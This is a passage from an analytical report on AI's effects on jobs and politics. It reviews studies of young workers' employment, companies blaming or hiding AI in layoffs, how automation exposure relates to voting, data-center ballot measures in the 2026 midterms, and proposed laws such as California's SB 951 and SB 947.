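The losses may not fall mainly on graduates. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), since updated with survey data to 2026, found that the number of workers under 30 in the most exposed quarter of occupations fell by about 9 percent between early 2023 and early 2026, and by about 15 percent among those without a bachelor's degree. These figures suggest that many of the people affected don't have a bachelor's degree, whereas Leicht expects the strongest reaction from parents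 whose children studied hard for a professional career.

### Is AI the cause?

Critics have other explanations for the decline. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed higher interest rates, while others pointed to overhiring at technology companies or remote work. Higher rates could hurt AI-exposed occupations in particular, since many of them are in industries that expanded quickly when borrowing was cheap.

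*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) tested this with monthly records of unemployment insurance claims. It found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and then leveled off. Once the study accounted for interest rates, AI exposure after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more about unemployment risk. Millions of LinkedIn profiles also showed that graduates from 2021 onward were less likely than earlier classes to enter exposed jobs, and this difference also appeared before ChatGPT.

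This is good evidence that AI did not start the decline, but weaker evidence about what has happened since. Most graduates who have never had a job cannot claim unemployment insurance, and the LinkedIn records of new jobs end in December 2024, just before the first AI agents that Leicht worried about. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and that it remained when they excluded technology firms and computing occupations.

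A weak job market may hit young workers first, whatever its cause. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used government data to compare young workers' employment in exposed jobs with their employment in other jobs, then subtracted the same difference for older workers. By the end of 2025, young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16 percent on this measure. The same calculation gives falls of about 15 and 18 percent after the recessions of 2001 and 2008, before generative AI existed.

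The recent decline still differs from those in the two recessions, when older workers in exposed industries also lost ground. This time their employment seems to have held steady. Meng and Chen also found that a decline of this size is unusual outside a downturn. However, their results depend on the data and method. In a separate household survey, they found a fall of about 12 percent when they added up workers nationally, but only 2 percent, which could easily be chance, when they weighted every combination of occupation and state equally.

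A more direct test is to compare employers that use AI with employers that do not. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026) did this in Denmark, updating a 2025 paper that had also found little effect. It surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accounting and software development, and linked their answers to official employment records. Two years after ChatGPT's release, using a chatbot had made no measurable difference to workers' earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent.

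Young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI had also fallen in Denmark. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots did not hire fewer young people or dismiss more of them than other workplaces did. If AI were replacing young workers, their employment would probably have fallen more where employers had adopted it.

The Danish records also end in December 2024 and concern chatbots, which are much less able than agents to do a junior employee's work unaided. An employer might also stop hiring juniors because it expects to adopt better AI later, and it would then look like a firm that does not use AI. In contrast to the Danish evidence, an American study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, cited by Meng and Chen, found slower junior hiring at firms that had adopted AI. That study inferred adoption from job advertisements asking for AI skills, and Humlum and Vestergaard doubt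 that such advertisements show which firms use the tools.

A Norwegian study with data going back to 2015 found a small but not statistically significant decline among young workers. One of the researchers told NTNU, Norway's university of science and technology, that it was "simply too early to tell" whether things would get worse.

The studies conflict less than they appear to, because those that find no effect mostly cover the period before AI agents were in use, while the gap in the American payroll records kept growing after that. AI probably explains little of the 2022 decline and more of the recent decline, but nobody has yet separated the two.

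As a rough calculation, suppose five million Americans aged 22 to 25 would be working in exposed occupations if those jobs had kept pace with others. A 19 percent gap would mean that 950,000 fewer of them work in those occupations, and a 2 percent gap would mean 100,000 fewer. The larger number is more than four times the AI-attributed layoffs since 2023 but less than a third of Hall's threshold, and many of these people have found other work.

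### Why employers blame AI or hide it

A company that hired too many people during the pandemic, or that is losing money, may prefer to describe its layoffs as part of a move to AI, which investors may like better than an admission of failure. Frank and colleagues call this "AI washing". Kate Fortmueller, who studies film and television workers, said that AI often seems to be "a convenient boogey-man" for cuts that executives already wanted to make (Cameron's *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (2026)). Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data company Lightcast, said she was not seeing mass replacement of workers in the data (Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026)).

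An employer can also truthfully attribute layoffs to AI when AI has not taken over anyone's work. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, the money for those jobs was going to AI. A company that dismisses 500 people to pay for computing power has made an AI-attributed layoff, but by the usual definition AI has not displaced them, because no machine is doing their work.

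Other employers have reasons to keep quiet. Saying that software has replaced staff can damage a company's reputation, as Briefly points out, and it could also alarm the remaining employees or start a dispute with a union.

New York requires businesses with 50 or more employees to file a notice before a mass layoff, and since March 2025 the form has included a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. An employer that ticks it must name the technology. In a little more than a year, over 160 companies filed notices and none blamed AI or automation, according to the National Law Review. They included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had talked publicly about adopting AI (HR Grapevine, *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs*, 2026). *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, December 2026) reported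 that there were still no such notices.

Employers nationwide attributed about 5 percent of the job cuts they announced in 2025 to AI. At that rate, about eight of New York's 160 companies would have ticked the box. The comparison is loose because it applies a share of job cuts to a number of companies, but it suggests that employers describe layoffs differently on an official form than in an announcement to investors.

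Some people in New York may have lost jobs to AI even though employers left the boxes empty. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until the state explains clearly what counts and whether employers have to answer. A manager who cut a team after buying AI software could sincerely believe that the budget was the reason. Connecticut and California have since passed their own disclosure laws.

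### What voters see

Voters mostly see the announcements. A large company says it will cut thousands of jobs and mentions AI, and a few weeks later the news reports Challenger's monthly total. Few people will know that Challenger does not verify the causes companies give. Leicht anticipated this when he said it would hardly matter whether AI had really destroyed the jobs in the headlines.

But the announcements come in bursts, and in 2026 the timing was bad for politicians who wanted to campaign on AI and jobs. From August through October, employers attributed fewer than 9,000 cuts to AI, and October's total was the lowest of the year. The midterms were on November 3, a month before Challenger published the much higher November figure. This may have made AI and jobs a less prominent issue, although gas and grocery prices would probably have mattered more anyway.

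Technology companies had made most of the AI-related announcements earlier in the year, but insurers and makers of household goods joined them in November. Ohio and Missouri, which both voted for Trump, were among the three states with the most announced cuts of all kinds that month. Leicht once thought Republicans could dismiss AI job losses as a problem for young professionals in Democratic cities. They would find that harder if the next announcements came from employers like Procter & Gamble.

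Job openings that never appear may be AI's largest effect on employment so far, but they are much less visible than layoffs. A graduate who gets no replies to her applications and still lives with her parents cannot see the jobs that firms decided not to advertise, and neither can her parents. They may be anxious about AI, but they have no particular employer to be angry with and no monthly total to quote.

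A recession could make the causes of job losses even harder to identify. Goldman expects AI to displace about 15 million American workers eventually, or just over 9 percent (PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026)). *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the bank's finding that firms have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, the jobless prosperity that Hall fears may not arrive, because unemployment would rise while the economy shrank. Voters might then attribute AI layoffs to the recession, or believe employers who wrongly blame AI for layoffs the recession caused.

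## Whether automation and fear of it change votes

AI has not yet displaced enough people for anyone to measure the effect on elections. But industrial robots have displaced factory workers for decades, and political scientists have studied how those workers vote. In Western Europe, people whose jobs robots could take are more likely than others to support the radical right, meaning nationalist parties that oppose immigration, such as Marine Le Pen's in France. There is little sign so far that office workers who fear AI are doing the same. In the American midterms of November 2026, voters opposed data centers almost everywhere they could, but hardly any said that AI had decided their vote.

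### How workers exposed to robots vote

In European Social Survey data from 11 West European countries, people in occupations that are easier to automate were more likely to say they had last voted for a radical-right party. On a scale of automation risk from zero to one, people at 0.6 were about four percentage points more likely to have done so than people at zero, and 16 points less likely to have voted for a mainstream right-wing party. Support for left-wing parties did not clearly differ.

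Automation risk was linked to support for the radical right among people who lived comfortably or were just coping on their income, but not among people who were already struggling. As their automation risk rose, those in the worst difficulty turned away from the mainstream left and tended not to vote. This supports Leicht's argument that fear of losing a job matters more in politics than actual job losses.

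These figures do not prove that automation changed anyone's vote. A machine operator and a teacher differ in many ways, and adjusting for education, income and union membership removes only some of the differences. Automation may also have changed people's jobs before the survey. If a robot replaces a man on an assembly line and he becomes a delivery driver, the survey would count him as safe because factory robots cannot do his new job.

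Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, dealt with this problem by looking at the jobs each person would probably have held before robots spread, rather than their current job. They estimated these from earlier employment patterns, then combined the estimate with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the person's country was adopting robots.

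Suppose that before robots arrived, 40 percent of people like the delivery driver worked in factories and 60 percent in shops. If factory work scores 0.8 for automation risk and shop work 0.2, his score is 0.44, whatever job he has now. The faster his country installs robots, the higher his exposure. A similar method for AI would count the graduates the accounting firm never hired, even if they now work in cafés.

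Across 13 West European countries, Anelli and colleagues found more support for the radical right among people more exposed to automation. The link remained when they controlled for hostility to immigration, fear of losing status, traditional values and globalization. This is a demanding test because automation may itself make people more hostile to immigrants, and controlling for that hostility would then hide part of automation's effect. But the countries that adopted robots fastest may also have changed in other ways that helped the radical right, so the method does not establish that automation caused the higher support.

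Studies agree less about whether automation helps the left. PRI's *Italian job part II* (2022) describes research in which exposure to robots also increased support for the radical left, though only about a third as strongly. Gingrich (2019), in *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?*, pooled 20 waves of an international survey and found that workers exposed to technological change were more likely to vote for right-wing populists, and also more likely to vote for the mainstream left. Automation may therefore lead some workers to look for a party that will redistribute income and others to look for one that will restore their former position.

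### Blaming immigrants and trade

Radical-right parties have mostly promised workers who lose their jobs to robots less immigration and more protection from foreign competition, rather than limits on robots. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 review by Aina Gallego and Thomas Kurer that links robots to support for economic nationalism as well as the far right. It also cites work by the political scientist Nicole Wu, who found that workers blame their insecurity on trade and immigration rather than on automation.

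Workers hurt by automation can easily blame imports or immigrants instead. A factory that buys robots may also import parts and hire foreign workers, and politicians have campaigned against imports and immigration for generations. Workers may not think much about the machines. In Norway, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots made workers only 2.6 percent more likely to say they feared that a machine would replace them, according to *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction*.

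Displacement could therefore change who governs without leading to any new rules on AI. An accounting graduate who cannot find work might blame accounting firms' offices in India or the foreign graduates they sponsor for H-1B visas. If enough graduates voted on that belief, visa rules would tighten, which would affect AI developers mainly by making it harder to hire foreign researchers.

AI may be harder to overlook than robots were, because its developers publicly predict that it will take people's jobs and employers name it when they announce layoffs. Battiston and colleagues found that in late 2024, 66 percent of people in the United States, Germany and Italy already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Massimo Anelli and others, who showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected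 support for taxing automation and regulating AI but not for ordinary redistribution, so people who can see what threatens their work may respond to the technology itself.

Voters do not necessarily reward a politician who talks about automation. Andrew Yang built his campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination around job losses from technology and, as Antoniades and colleagues note, did not win broad support. His campaign predated ChatGPT, but Battiston and colleagues point to later research in which voters responded less to candidates who promised to protect workers from automation and AI than to those who promised protection from offshoring.

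### Whether office workers would react in the same way

White-collar workers are now more worried than manual workers about losing their jobs to AI. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a June and July 2026 survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United States, Britain, Denmark and India. About 40 percent of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29 percent of manual and service workers. Julian Jacobs works at Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey.

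Many of these office workers have an adequate income but fear losing it, a position associated with radical-right voting in Europe. Among the roughly 6,000 workers who said how they would vote, Jacobs found no link between feeling threatened and favoring right-wing or populist parties, which would be expected if office workers reacted as factory workers did. Jacobs also found no significant difference between white-collar workers and the rest. Some of those who expected AI to harm jobs across their industry were less likely than others to support such parties.

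In a separate set of questions put to 1,667 British workers, white-collar workers who thought AI would replace them held more left-wing views on redistribution and corporate power than those who felt safe. Among manual and service workers, fear of replacement had no clear connection with economic views.

These results are less firm than the European ones because they come from a single survey, in which people's politics may have shaped their fears. Expecting to be replaced is also different from being afraid of AI. Among workers who expected AI to take their own job, roughly half of those who valued work mainly for its purpose, company or status thought AI would increase the work available in their industry, compared with 23 percent of those who worked mainly for the money. People who expect to move to a better job have little reason to vote in anger, and counting them as threatened would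 hide the reaction of people who expect to end up worse off.

The survey may also help explain why money does not always calm workers, since a payment that replaces their salary does not give them back their profession. Gingrich found that differences in how governments compensated people affected by technological change had little effect on how those people voted. Where public spending and labor regulation did make a difference, they were associated with more votes for both the left and right-wing populists. Jacobs asked workers what guaranteed income would persuade them to quit. The offers were hypothetical, but one in five refused even 120 percent of their salary, and workers who valued the job for its own sake were the most likely to refuse.

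If this is right, compensation would calm workers less than Hall hopes and less than Sterri and Skjelbred fear. However, Gingrich's evidence concerns earlier technology and programs such as early retirement, which graduates could not use.

Some evidence also comes from real elections, but it concerns jobs that AI created. Antoniades and colleagues used millions of job advertisements to measure AI hiring in American counties between the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. Something else, such as a growing university, might affect both a county's hiring and its politics. So they estimated each county's expected AI hiring from its mix of occupations and the national surge in AI jobs after ChatGPT appeared.

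The researchers found that an increase of about 0.1 percent in AI's share of vacancies raised the Democratic vote by 3.4 percentage points. The Democratic gain was about five points in counties that leaned Republican and two in Democratic strongholds. They think that moderate voters rewarded Joe Biden's party for a stronger local economy, and that AI jobs attracted graduates who already leaned left.

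An effect of this size from so few jobs is hard to believe. The researchers controlled for imports, robots and COVID-19, but counties with more AI vacancies may still have been doing well for other reasons. If voters reward the president's party for AI hiring, Republicans would have benefited once Trump took office. Displacement could instead hurt the president's party, as unemployment usually does.

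### What happens when politicians raise the issue

Workers' fears matter more in elections if a politician can use them. Battiston and colleagues tested this in October and early November 2024 with 11,418 people, about a third of them in each of the United States, Germany and Italy. Most participants read one of three statements about automation and AI by a fictional politician, and a control group of 3,304 read nothing. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two.

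Participants then said whether politicians should intervene, gave their reasons, and chose whether to sign one of three matching petitions on Change.org. In the control group, 64 percent wanted intervention and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. The table gives the difference each statement made, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses | Willing to sign a petition |
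|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The claim in the paper's title, that politicizing AI makes people harder to mobilize, holds only for the optimistic and balanced statements. The pessimistic statement, which is the closest to what a populist would say, made people more supportive of government action but did not change their willingness to sign anything. These results suggest that a politician who attacked AI would win agreement but gain few activists.

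About 43 percent of all participants said they would sign a petition, but around 3 percent did so when they reached the website. Just over half of those signatures went to the balanced petition and 36 percent to the pessimistic one. In a follow-up survey of 2,991 participants about two months later, the statements no longer had any measurable effect on policy views.

The experiment is a weak guide to a long campaign, because a real candidate would repeat the message for months and could point to layoffs in the news. It also predates the use of AI agents and most layoffs attributed to AI. None of the statements significantly changed how likely participants thought they were to lose their own jobs. Battiston and colleagues conclude that participants were more concerned about the country than about themselves. A politician might get a stronger response from people who had begun to worry about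 their own jobs.

### Where exposed workers live

In the United States, the places most exposed to AI vote differently from those most exposed to robots. Brookings' *Automation perpetuates the red-blue divide* found that earlier automation threatened Republican districts most, including rural Alabama and industrial Indiana. It quotes the economist Jed Kolko's warning that automation is almost impossible to separate from a district's other economic and demographic features. Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts* explains that generative AI affects office work more, whereas earlier automation mainly disrupted the work of less educated, lower-paid people.

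Brookings' *The political geography of AI exposure* finds that 62 of the 100 counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024, a high share given that Republicans win the great majority of American counties. The finding gives some support to Leicht's earlier suggestion that Republicans could treat AI job losses as other people's problem. But the other 38 counties did not vote Democratic, and exposed workers in any county may vote differently from their neighbors.

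If job losses are concentrated in safe Democratic areas, they may affect primaries more than general elections. Manhattan will elect Democrats even if its office workers are angry, but those workers can vote for different Democrats in the primary. In June 2026, candidates endorsed by Zohran Mamdani, New York City's democratic socialist mayor, defeated incumbents in several congressional primaries. Fortune (2026) connected these results with Brookings research showing that between 14 and 19 percent of Manhattan's workers are in occupations where AI already automates tasks. But the results could also reflect Manhattan's high rents and many young left-wing voters, and Mamdani's movement was strong before many people feared AI. Showing that exposure to AI mattered would require comparing districts that differ in exposure but are similar in these other ways.

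The workers who would suffer most from displacement may not be the graduates whom Leicht expects to cause alarm. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* that 37.1 million Americans have jobs highly exposed to AI. About 26.5 million of them are in occupations whose workers are generally well placed to change jobs. Another 6.1 million would find it much harder. Most of these do clerical work, and 86 percent are women. They differ from the factory workers in the European research and from young professionals in Manhattan, so neither group's voting is a good guide to theirs.

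### Data centers in the 2026 midterms

The elections of November 3, 2026 were the first American national elections since AI agents came into wide use. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. As of November 5, with some races still undecided, they had also gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). These gains will give them more than half of the country's state chambers, a position they lost in the 2010 elections.

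*Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centers, the largest wave of such votes on record. Opponents of data centers won 40 of them. Voters approved five complete bans, 12 partial bans, three six-month moratoriums and seven other measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them. They defeated 13 proposals that would have helped data centers or expressed support for them. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for data centers and some other developments.

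A few days later, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that when his firm asked voters after the election, AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (quoted in Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). AI had done no better in the April Fox News poll that Hall cited.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose a woman in Ohio chooses her Senate candidate because groceries cost too much, and votes on the same ballot to ban data centers in her town because she doesn't want one nearby. If a pollster asks what drove her vote, she will say the cost of groceries. She would name AI only if it mattered more to her than every other issue, whereas voting for the ban required only an opinion on data centers.

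Buchanan's firm also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, and respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Many people apparently wanted action against AI companies without choosing a candidate for that reason.

A candidate's position on data centers can also change few votes if the opponent's position is similar. In Pennsylvania, the Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, promoted a $20 billion Amazon investment in data centers in 2025. By August 2026 he was imposing binding standards on their electricity costs and water use. *A tech issue driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026) reports that his Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, promised a statewide moratorium and called him the "biggest data centre cheerleader in the nation". Someone who opposed data centers could have voted for either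 of them. Shapiro won the election. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said that places that passed restrictions did not differ much in how Democratic or Republican they were.

The places that voted were also unusual. Of the 38 measures planned for the year as of September, 31 came from citizens' petitions, so most of these communities already had organized opponents (Byrne, 2026, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*). A petition can force a vote with few signatures. In Clarksville, Arkansas, 425 were enough to force a December vote on up to $50 billion in bonds for data center equipment (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). The contests were also concentrated in Ohio, which had 21 of the 41 held on November 3.

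This selection makes 40 out of 41 a poor estimate of how the whole country would vote, but the opposition extends beyond a few angry towns. In a July Quinnipiac poll, nearly three quarters of Pennsylvania voters said they did not want data centers near them. Opponents also won all six measures decided earlier in the year, and in some places they have forced recall elections against local officials.

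Cygnal's figure is also limited, because Buchanan gave it during an online discussion and a question about what drove someone's vote leaves out second and third reasons. A voter who was angry that data centers had raised her electricity bill might well have answered "the cost of living". The figure is good evidence that few people thought of AI as their main issue, but it may miss some of AI's influence on the issues they named.

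### Bills, water and jobs

The measures were mostly about land and resources. One in Grove City, Ohio, gives voters the final decision on any development that exceeds 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Another, in Perry, Ohio, requires developers who want certain tax incentives to give the community financial guarantees. Neither would stop an employer from replacing staff with AI.

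Voters had broader complaints, including electricity bills, water and the environment. Persily thought these objections were reasonable, even though wider anxiety about AI also affected how people saw data centers. People in Buchanan's focus groups called data centers "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", and some worried about surveillance. When he explained that data centers support services such as Netflix, some replied that those services already worked well enough.

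The remark about nobody working there is a complaint about how few jobs a data center provides once it is built, not a fear that the computers inside will replace accountants. Concern about jobs could also lead people to support a data center, since building one employs many construction workers. The results can't show how many votes came from each motive, because a ballot records only yes or no. The text of the measures and the complaints voters made suggest that local drawbacks mattered more than fear of displacement.

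A ban on data centers fits Hall's definition of a backlash, so the midterms show a backlash against data centers at a time when unemployment was low. Hall could still argue that his prediction holds, because it was about anger over lost jobs, and no comparable set of measures dealt with AI at work. The distinction may matter less to AI developers, who are denied the same computing power whether a town refuses a data center to protect its water supply or to protect jobs.

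### Which candidates talked about work

Several candidates campaigned on data centers, but most promised to protect household budgets. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat trying to win back a Senate seat in Ohio, said he would make data centers pay the full cost of their electricity. Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida, promised to protect families from data centers that raise their bills. Kathy Hochul, New York's Democratic governor, ordered a one-year moratorium on large new data centers.

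Paige Cognetti, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, came closer to a message about work. She said in an advertisement that big companies had come before, taken what they wanted and left a mess behind. Garekar connects this to Pennsylvania's loss of its steel, clothing and furniture industries in the 1980s and 1990s, when unemployment in some areas neared 20 percent. Cognetti drew on the memory of those lost jobs, but the new threat she named was data centers, and she did not say that AI would take jobs.

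Garekar wrote in August that AI was becoming nearly as important as abortion had been in the 2022 midterms, judging by the attention it received from voters, candidates and the media. Buchanan's poll suggests that AI fell far short of that. Attention was a poor guide partly because politicians were reacting to one another. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas and a supporter of AI, asked for an audit of data center development as his race tightened, but lost. Groups funded by AI investors supported candidates in both parties.

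Fear about work was easier to find in conversation than in advertisements. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas, Michigan and elsewhere, met young union members in Michigan who worried about the careers they were just starting. Some voters feared spending years training and going into debt for jobs that AI would then eliminate. This is close to the reaction Leicht predicts from graduates, although Mamo heard it from working-class people too. In his experience, most voters were "mad that they felt like the world was spinning faster" and that they had less control over it, rather than angry about anything specific that AI had done.

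A candidate who wanted their votes would have needed policies to offer, and Mamo did not think his side had a good set yet. He mentioned job training and possible rules on AI-related layoffs, but conceded that such rules would be hard to enforce because a government would first have to show that automation had caused the layoff.

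## What governments propose to regulate

Members of parliament rarely talk about compensating people who lose work to AI. Political scientists have generally expected automation to produce demands for compensation, because people who lose work need money. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) studied 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. When politicians proposed a response to AI's effects on work, they usually wanted to help employers and governments adopt AI. The laws passed so far mostly regulate how employers use AI and do little to slow the training of new models.

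### What politicians say about AI and work

Chueri and Törnberg searched the speeches for words related to AI and automation in each parliament's languages and found 19,411 candidates. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model then identified 5,317 that connected AI with work. It recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity and which of four responses the speaker proposed, up to two per speech. The model was not given the speaker's party. As a check, a person also coded 538 of the speeches. The person and the model agreed about 98 percent of the time on whether a speech concerned AI and work, and somewhat less often on the response.

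Enablement and investment, such as public money for AI infrastructure or help for firms that adopt AI, made up 55.2 percent of the responses. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8 percent, training 20.6 percent and compensation 2.3 percent.

The figure for compensation is low partly because it excludes retraining, which earlier research often counted as help for workers harmed by automation. Less than half of the discussion of training was about retraining employees, and the rest was about schools and AI researchers. Adding employee retraining to compensation brings the figure to roughly 12 percent of all responses, still far behind enablement.

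The expectation could still turn out to be right. AI has displaced few people so far, so there is no large group of voters with losses to compensate. Chueri and Törnberg think visible displacement could strengthen demands for compensation, which fits Hall's view that radical demands come only after unemployment rises.

The largest topic in the regulation category was protection for copyright, creative work and the media. Safeguards against job displacement made up 27 percent of the category, or about 6 percent of all responses.

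Radical-right parties favored AI adoption. Like conservatives, liberals and Christian democrats, they presented AI as an opportunity in more than three quarters of the speeches in which they took a clear view. The radical left presented it as a threat in about nine out of ten such speeches and mostly wanted restrictions. Social democrats described threats and opportunities about equally but leaned toward adoption, and greens were evenly split between adoption and regulation. In Western Europe, workers exposed to robots tend to favor the radical right. If office workers exposed to AI did the same, they would strengthen parties that currently want to speed up its adoption, though those parties might change their position to keep these voters.

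AI and work is still a minor subject in parliament, though speeches about it rose from about 0.2 percent of all speeches in 2023 to just under 0.6 percent in early 2026. The study covers only lower houses, so it leaves out the US Senate, where several of the best-known American bills on AI and jobs began.

Voters may want more regulation than these speeches suggest. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found that they preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation. For AI in the workplace, however, respondents had no clear preference between government rules and self-regulation by companies.

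### The main proposals

The table lists the main kinds of non-tax measures on AI and work, with a leading American example of each. The last column shows whether each measure would slow employers' use of AI, the training of new models, or neither.

| Measure | Example | Status in December 2026 | Would slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting of AI layoffs | Hawley and Warner's bill | Before Congress | Neither |
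| Advance notice that names AI | California's SB 951 | Signed; starts January 2027 | Neither |
| Human sign-off | California's rule for lawyers | Signed | AI use, slightly |
| Staffing rules | Human operators in self-driving trucks in California | Vetoed in 2023 and 2024 | AI use |
| Limits on automated firing | California's SB 947 | Signed; starts July 2027 | AI use in management, slightly |
| Data center moratorium | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill | Before Congress | AI use and training |
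| Expanded unemployment insurance | Wyden's draft | Published in October 2026 | Neither |

### Reporting layoffs

Congress has concentrated on finding out how AI is affecting jobs. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026 that explicitly address these effects, mainly through better data and training.

The best-known proposal is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Under the bill, companies and federal agencies would report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Giella reports that members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. One of them, Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said it would also provide data on changes in hiring. If so, the data might reveal hiring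 freezes like the accounting firm's.

Such a law can only collect what employers are willing to report. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. In New York, no employer has ticked the box for automation, which suggests that many would not report it.

Another approach would rely less on employers' explanations. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, has proposed adding questions about AI use to federal surveys and requiring employers to disclose AI's role in mass layoffs. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) recounts a July hearing on his bill, at which the economist Liya Palagashvili suggested linking firms' survey answers to their actual hiring and wages. Statisticians could then compare firms that use AI with firms that do not, as Humlum and Vestergaard did in Denmark, without asking managers why they cut jobs.

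### California's notice law

California enacted its own reporting law, SB 951, on September 30, 2026. The state already required employers to give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more people within 30 days at a site that employs at least 75. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), if AI or other automation is a substantial cause of the layoffs, employers will have to add details to the notice, including how many jobs are affected, which tasks the technology will take over and what type of technology it is. The state will publish a summary every quarter. The law sets no start date, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

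The law does not slow automation, because the 60-day wait already existed and an employer can replace as many people as it likes once it has given notice. Employers also decide whether AI was a substantial cause, at least until someone challenges them.

The original bill was much stricter. It would have required 90 days' notice whenever technology displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. Larger employers would have had to give displaced workers the first chance to apply for other jobs in the company. The versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) also show that, until late in the process, employers would have had to notify the state when AI led them to stop hiring for an occupation, or face fines of up to $500 a day.

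That last provision would have been the most useful for measuring displacement, since most of the decline in young workers' employment comes from reduced hiring. Lawmakers replaced it with a report on AI and hiring, due by January 2028. The report may recommend notices of hiring stops, but it doesn't have to, and a summary of existing research would satisfy the law. The accounting firm could therefore withhold seventy graduate jobs without telling anyone.

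Connecticut's similar disclosure rule for mass layoffs took effect in October. European Union law instead requires employers to consult workers' representatives before collective redundancies, whatever the cause, so employers can't avoid the consultation by blaming the economy rather than AI.

### Human sign-off and staffing rules

Some laws require a person to remain responsible for work that AI could do. California now prohibits lawyers from delegating core legal work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also describes a new law that protects doctors' right to use their own judgment when AI is part of a patient's care.

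Rules like these protect clients and patients, but they save few jobs if checking takes much less time than doing the work. A law firm that once employed five junior lawyers to write briefs might keep one to review what AI writes. An accounting firm under a similar rule would need someone to sign each audit, but that person would probably be an experienced accountant rather than a graduate.

A staffing rule protects more jobs because it sets a minimum number of workers. If every self-driving truck needed a human operator on board, a company with 1,000 trucks on the road would need 1,000 operators and would save little by automating. The California legislature passed bills to require this for heavy trucks in 2023 and 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

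Neither kind of rule restricts AI training. A strict staffing rule could reduce developers' revenue, but one that covered only trucks would not affect the revenue a developer earns from an office agent.

### Limits on automated hiring and firing

California's SB 947, nicknamed the "No Robo Bosses Act", concerns software that judges individual workers. Suppose a delivery company's software flags a driver as too slow and recommends firing him. From July 2027, the company may not fire him on that basis alone. If the software's output is the company's main reason for firing him, a person must check it against other evidence, such as his personnel file or his supervisor's evaluation. The company must disregard the output if the other evidence does not support it.

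Employers must give written notice to workers dismissed mainly because of such software, and those workers can ask which of their data it used. According to GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), the penalty is $500 per violation, and a union can waive the law in a contract that provides its own protection.

The central rule covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring. The law might make some employers slower to automate management, but it does not stop executives from replacing a whole department with AI, because a person would have made that decision.

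Unions supported both California bills, and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed them over compliance costs and penalties (Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026)). Newsom had vetoed a predecessor of SB 947 in 2025 (Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026)), so within a year he became more willing to regulate AI at work. The limited scope of the final bills may also have made them easier to sign.

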